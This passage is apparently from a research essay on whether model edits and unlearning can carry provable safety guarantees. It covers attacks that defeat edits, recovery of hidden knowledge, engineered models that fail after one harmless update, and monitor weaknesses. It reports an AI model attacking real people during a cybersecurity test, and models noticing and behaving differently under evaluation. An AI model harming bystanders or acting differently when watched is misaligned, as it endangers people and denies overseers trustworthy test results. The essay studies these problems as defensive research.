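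Mistakes in such lists would carry over to any guarantee based on them. When Huang and colleagues checked 200 edits from each of three benchmarks, about 90% of the lists were free of errors and conflicts. For the rest, an editor could satisfy the specification and still leave a fact wrong, or change one that should have stayed the same.

### No standard for a correct edit

Better lists would not settle every case, because some edits have no agreed set of consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Revision adds a sentence to a set of beliefs and removes others if consistency requires it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). There are usually several ways to restore consistency. The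 standard theory, AGM, can choose between them with a ranking of possible worlds (*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, 2026), but logic alone doesn't determine the ranking.

Suppose we edit a model to state that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from another country, so it is unclear what nationality the edited model should give for Obama. Simpler edits can have the same problem. An edit stating that the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

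Hase and colleagues describe twelve open problems, several of which affect the definition of locality. The right conclusion from new evidence depends on what the model already believes, so the same edit can have different scopes in different models. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or context to help interpret it. It is also unclear whether a language model should behave like an agent with beliefs or like a database. Changing a single entry is normal in a database, where the owner is responsible for keeping entries consistent, but an agent that changed one belief without adjusting any others would be irrational.

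To get a clear standard, they built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. A person's school, for example, affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model calculates the right probabilities after an edit:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school), summed over all schools.

Suppose the evidence for an edit gives a 95% chance that someone attended school A and a 5% chance that they attended school B. If 40% of A's graduates and 2% of B's become politicians, the probability that this person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 38%. The person's occupation is therefore neither a protected fact nor one with a definite new answer.

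Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on text about this world and edited it with rank-one fine-tuning. Every edit succeeded, and accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit changed the Bayesian model's most likely answer to a dependent question, the edited transformer gave the new answer only 1% of the time. A benchmark that treated occupation as protected, because it doesn't follow logically from schooling, would penalise the transformer for giving the Bayesian answer. The transformer was small and lacked basic logical skills, so larger models may do better. Hase and colleagues note that their Bayesian model is only one of several reasonable choices.

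### Scope by convention

A bound on side effects therefore needs a specified scope. More generally, it needs a target function f* that gives the right output for every input it covers:

d(f*(x), f′(x)) ≤ ε.

For protected inputs, f* is the original model f. For the rest of the covered inputs, someone has to supply it.

One reply is that people can agree on f* for a narrow use, as engineers do when they write a specification. This works well for a closed set of questions. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about 50 shops, with ten facts per shop and 20 fixed wordings for each fact. The company can decide that a new address changes a shop's postcode and nearest station and nothing else. There are 10,000 possible questions, so running the edited model on all of them gives an exact guarantee if its output is deterministic. The company doesn't need to settle any question about rational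 belief. It can leave ambiguous questions out of the specification, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The convention is much harder to apply once customers can type anything. The company has to decide which texts ask for the address, which ask for something that depends on it, and which are unrelated. "Can I walk there from the river?" isn't on the list, but its answer may change when the shop moves. A classifier could sort such questions, but the proof wouldn't cover its mistakes, just as it doesn't cover those of SERAC's scope classifier.

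## What must a guarantee cover to be useful for safety edits?

The operator of a safety edit can't list every question the model will have to answer, as a company can for its shop assistant, because the questions come from the people the edit is meant to stop. For example, an edit might be meant to end a chat model's help with growing dangerous pathogens and leave everything else intact, including its help with ordinary biology and medicine. A guarantee has to cover each way this edit could fail.

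### Prompts chosen to defeat the edit

Assume that the edit fails on one dangerous request in a million. For someone who asks once, that is close to perfect. But a person who badly wants the help can keep rewording the request, and only has to succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N,

which reaches 63% at a million attempts. A search that uses its earlier failures would probably need far fewer, and once one person has found a working prompt, everyone else can copy it. An average guarantee, such as the selectivity theorem for gates, doesn't limit this risk. The guarantee has to hold for every prompt in the dangerous class.

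Gates are also weak here because the theorem limits how often a gate fires by mistake, whereas a safety edit fails when the gate stays off by mistake. The model then answers a dangerous request as fully as it did before the edit. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) left a method that works this way out of their comparison of ways to remove hazardous knowledge. It outperformed the others, but it filters prompts before they reach the model, so the knowledge may still be in the weights.

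### Real prompts and long contexts

A guarantee for "every prompt" must cover every text that a user can send. The certified radii for a standard transformer are far too small for that, since changing a single token leads outside the certified ball. As future work, Uddin and colleagues suggest a certificate that measures distance by the number of changed tokens. It would cover real texts, but the number of texts grows very quickly with each additional change. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 10 million variants that differ in one token and 50 trillion that differ in two. Nobody can check these one at a time, and a proper rewording changes most of the tokens.

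The text around a request also matters. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes "superficial editing", in which an edited model gives the new answer to the bare question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. The researchers edited facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct with AlphaEdit and other methods. On the usual tests, AlphaEdit had 100% edit success and about 90% locality. When other text came before the question, the old answer returned in 35% to 73% of cases, depending on the kind of text.

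These rates don't show how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built their test sets from cases in which it had occurred. But a single case is enough to show that a guarantee for a question alone doesn't extend to the same question in a longer text. A guarantee for the pathogen edit would have to cover contexts up to the maximum length the model accepts, which for many current models is long enough to fit whole books.

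### Whole outputs and agent runs

Most of the guarantees for language models concern one prediction at a time. Let p be the largest probability, after any possible text, that the edited model picks a different next token from the original when the two share their random draws as far as possible. Then

Pr[the outputs differ anywhere in T tokens] ≤ T · p.

A per-token probability p of one in a million allows up to a 10% chance of some difference over the 100,000 tokens that an agent might write in a long task. This bound is nearly tight, since the total is 9.5% if the chance is exactly one in a million at every token, independently of the others. To guarantee a total of at most 0.1%, p would have to be at most one in 100 million.

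KL divergence needs an even stricter limit. If the divergence is at most κ after every possible text, the divergence for the whole output is at most Tκ, and by a standard inequality the chance of a difference is at most

√(Tκ/2).

With κ = 10⁻⁶ and T = 100,000, this is 22%. Benchmarks also report an average divergence over test prompts, which is much weaker than a limit that holds after every text.

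Many differences between the original and edited models' outputs would be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. But the bound counts all differences equally, and it doesn't limit how far the outputs diverge after the first one. The result might be a differently worded explanation in a conversation, but when an agent is writing a command, one changed token could delete the wrong file.

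When a model works as an agent, its actions can also contradict its answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

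For the pathogen edit, the guarantee has to cover the model's actions as well as its answers. A model proven to refuse every direct question might still order materials or run an analysis as one step of a longer task.

### Complete removal

An edit that changes nothing is perfectly local, so a locality guarantee alone can't show that an edit is safe. A safety edit also needs a guarantee that the model no longer gives dangerous help, and no finite list of tests can provide one.

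Łucki and colleagues show that a model can pass these tests and still retain the knowledge an edit was meant to remove. They examined a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had been edited with an unlearning method called RMU to remove hazardous knowledge. The edit appeared effective because accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It appeared local because accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. The best of several attempts to recover the knowledge brought accuracy on dangerous biology back to 64.7%.

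Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods largely hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Their results cover one small model and methods from 2024, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how much practical help a model can give. The results don't show that removal is impossible, but they are strong evidence against accepting a low test score as proof that knowledge has been removed.

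Edits to single facts leave traces too. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for one change to the edited weights that would undo many ROME or MEMIT edits. They fitted the change on one set of edited facts and tested it on others. In three models, it made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the test facts. The change had not been fitted to those facts, so the old answers must have come from the rest of the model. Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without overwriting them.

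How complete the removal has to be depends on what access people have. If they can only send prompts, it may be enough that no prompt brings the help back. If they have the weights, restoring the help should not take much less work than teaching it to a model that never had it. Łucki and colleagues use a similar standard, calling unlearning unsuccessful if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little to do with the removed knowledge.

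Removal and preservation can also conflict. If a dangerous answer just combines ten ordinary biology answers, and the edit must preserve all ten, anyone who asks the ten questions can still assemble the dangerous answer. No editing method can prevent this, so someone has to decide which of the ten to give up.

### Other safety behaviours and other edits

The protected inputs should include every situation in which the model already behaves safely. An edit that stops the model from helping with pathogens would not be worthwhile if it also made the model more willing to assist with fraud. Such a side effect is plausible because narrow training can cause broad misalignment.

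A guarantee over ordinary traffic wouldn't prevent it. If the original model refuses one prompt in a thousand, an edit could remove every refusal and still leave 99.9% of its outputs unchanged. Refusals, honesty and obedience to a stop command each need their own guarantee. For such behaviours, the requirement can be one-sided:

Pr[f′(x) is unsafe] ≤ Pr[f(x) is unsafe] + ε for every x in the group.

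The edited model may then become safer than the original, which the usual definition of locality would count as a side effect.

An operator will probably also make more than one safety edit, because people keep finding new problems. Guarantees proved for each edit separately don't always hold when the edits are combined. For example, if a refusal leads the next most likely answer by 3 logits and each of two edits can shrink that lead by up to 2, either edit alone provably preserves the refusal, but both together may reverse it.

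If each proof instead covers only the change from the previous model, the limits add up. A hundred edits that may each change at most 0.1% of the outputs can change up to 10% in total. Only edits with exactly zero effect on the protected inputs avoid this. The alternative is to redo the full proof for the resulting model after every edit.

### Later training and rounding

Developers and customers often train a model further after it has passed its safety tests. Łucki and colleagues found that enough further training on harmless data fully restored the hazardous knowledge that each method they compared was meant to suppress. A guarantee that holds only for the exact weights at the time of the edit stops applying as soon as further training changes those weights.

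In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden answers, and robust if it stays aligned after one training step of any size on a given dataset. They prove that no test of a model's inputs and outputs, even an unlimited one, can certify robustness. The dataset may be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

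Different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, two models that compute f(x) = a·b·x, one with a = b = 1 and the other with a = 10 and b = 0.1, both give f(x) = x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. A training step that adds 0.01·b to a and 0.01·a to b raises f(1) from 1 to 1.02 in the first model and from 1 to 2.00 in the second.

A large network has far more freedom of this kind. Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows in proportion to its number of hidden parameters. They also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and the refusal of harmful requests, but failed after a single harmless update. They designed them to fail this way and haven't shown that ordinary training produces such models. The result matters most to people who receive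 an edited model from a source they don't fully trust.

The theorem doesn't apply to anyone who can analyse the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box of acceptable weights, which provides the right type of guarantee because it covers all later training that ends inside the box. But someone with a copy of the model can train it until its weights are outside the box and not move them back.

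Quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, can undo an edit without any training. With 16 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.13 apart. An edit that moves a weight from 0.21 to 0.25 then has no effect, because both round to 0.20. An edit from 0.25 to 0.28 changes the weight more than intended, from 0.20 to 0.33. After rounding, a null-space edit that was exact will usually change some of the outputs it was meant to preserve.

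Rounding to 16 levels can change each weight by up to 0.067. The margins that Uddin and colleagues leave for rounding errors can be as small as 10⁻⁹, so a proof of that kind would almost certainly not hold after this change. The safest course is to prove the guarantee for the quantised model itself.

### A checkable definition of harm

All of these requirements refer to "dangerous" requests or "unsafe" answers, so a proof needs a rule that decides, for any request x and answer y, whether the pair is harmful. Every skill that Uddin and colleagues remove has such a rule, but they write that for real harmful abilities, whether an answer shows the skill is "contested and, in general, undecidable".

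Checking whether a model gives any forbidden answer is trivial, as Bakman and colleagues say it is, only if somebody can list the forbidden pairs of questions and answers. Their own example pairs a question about bombs with any answer that gives usable instructions, and someone still has to judge what is usable. For pathogens, that judgment depends on what the reader already knows and what else the model has told them, because a paragraph that is harmless to a student may give an expert the step they were missing.

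One solution is to let a classifier decide which answers are harmful, and to prove that no answer scores above some threshold. But if the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers, an adversary will look for those.

Another option is to choose a wider class that is easier to recognise, such as all questions about viruses. This would simplify the proof and make mistakes at the border matter less. But the edit would be much less local, because the model could no longer help doctors and students with a large part of medicine.

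### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning avoids the need to define harm by defining what to remove as a list of training documents. The ideal result is a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without those documents. In the usual definition, adapted from the privacy literature,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models, and the same with the two models exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning.

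*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that meets this standard by continuing to train on the remaining data while adding random noise. These steps don't use the documents to be forgotten, so they can only weaken the documents' influence. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't rely on assumptions that practical networks rarely satisfy, such as having a single best set of weights.

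This guarantee is strong in some respects. If both models get the same prompts or the same further training, the results stay just as hard to tell apart. It covers adversarial prompts and later training more easily than any other guarantee in this field.

Certified unlearning guarantees that the unlearned model is similar to a retrained model, not that it behaves safely. A retrained model might still infer the dangerous steps from ordinary textbooks. If it would help with 20% of dangerous requests, an unlearned model with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ could help with anywhere from 18% to 22% of them and still satisfy the certificate. Uddin and colleagues likewise write that certified unlearning certifies a process rather than the behaviour of the resulting model. The certificate is also not a locality guarantee, because it compares the unlearned model with the retrained model rather than the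 original.

### Tests that a model recognises

No proof covers all of this, so operators rely on test scores, which are becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

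A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a score. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a the rate of harmful help in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The measured rate is

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With s = 96%, a = 0 and b = 10%, testers would measure a rate of 0.4%. If the same model suspected a test in only 10% of real conversations, the rate across all real conversations would be 9%.

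Nobody knows whether the real numbers are similar, because a model can suspect a test and behave no differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the best available evidence. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, so outsiders can't correct the scores for it.

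Testing on a random sample of real conversations would reduce the risk that a model behaves differently on tests, since it can't treat two identical inputs differently except by chance. A proof derived from the model's weights avoids this risk because it holds for every input in the region it covers, whether or not the input resembles a test.

A full explanation of how the model produces dangerous help would make such a proof much easier, since an editor could then find and close every route to that help, but such an explanation now looks distant. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks because a complete account of the mechanisms had proven difficult and the company needed tools that would help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's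 team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the company Goodfire, which found neurons easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, and help with pathogens makes up a tiny share of that text, so an explanation could leave out this ability and lose hardly any accuracy.

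### Requirements and available guarantees

The table compares the requirements with five kinds of guarantee. "Relative" means that the guarantee holds only in comparison with a retrained model.

| Requirement | Gate that stays off | Average bound | Region certificate | Box of weights | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts chosen by an adversary | Preservation only | No | Inside the region | Only for listed situations | Relative |
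| Real prompts and long contexts | Preservation only | Texts like the sample | Very short texts, tiny models | Texts like the sample | Relative |
| Whole outputs and agent runs | Preservation only | Weakens with length | Not yet | Small games only | Relative |
| Complete removal | No | No | Simply defined skills | On average | Relative |
| Other safety behaviours | While the gate is off | If sampled | If specified | If specified | No |
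| Many edits together | While all gates are off | Limits add up | New proof needed | Inside the box | Limits add up |
| Later fine-tuning and quantisation | Gate may shift | No | New proof needed | Inside the box | Relative |
| Checkable definition of harm | Needed to set the gate | Needed to count failures | Needed for the proof | Needed to count failures | Replaced by a list of documents |

No column meets every requirement, and combining columns is hard. The gate offers the best preservation guarantee for real language models but does not guarantee removal. The region certificates prove both, but only in very small networks.

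A monitor can make up for gaps in a safety edit's guarantee if the two rarely fail on the same requests. Suppose the edit fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 and the monitor on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one request in 100,000. In the worst case, the monitor fails on every request that defeats the edit, so both fail on one in 1,000, the same rate as the edit alone. An adversary will look for requests that defeat both. An unusual request that the edit doesn't cover may also be one that the monitor's designers never considered.

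Monitors are also less dependable than this argument requires. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

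Even so, the operator's view seems right for some uses. If an edit corrects a company's address, users have no reason to attack it, a mistake does little harm, and the company can switch the edit off within minutes. A gate with a log and some routine checks is probably enough assurance for such an edit. The view is also defensible for a safety edit to a model that only its developer can run, if the edit is one of several barriers and someone can stop a bad run before it does damage.

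Pairing the edit with a monitor fails for a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can make every user run the monitor, and any user can train the model further, so the edit would have to meet all eight requirements by itself.
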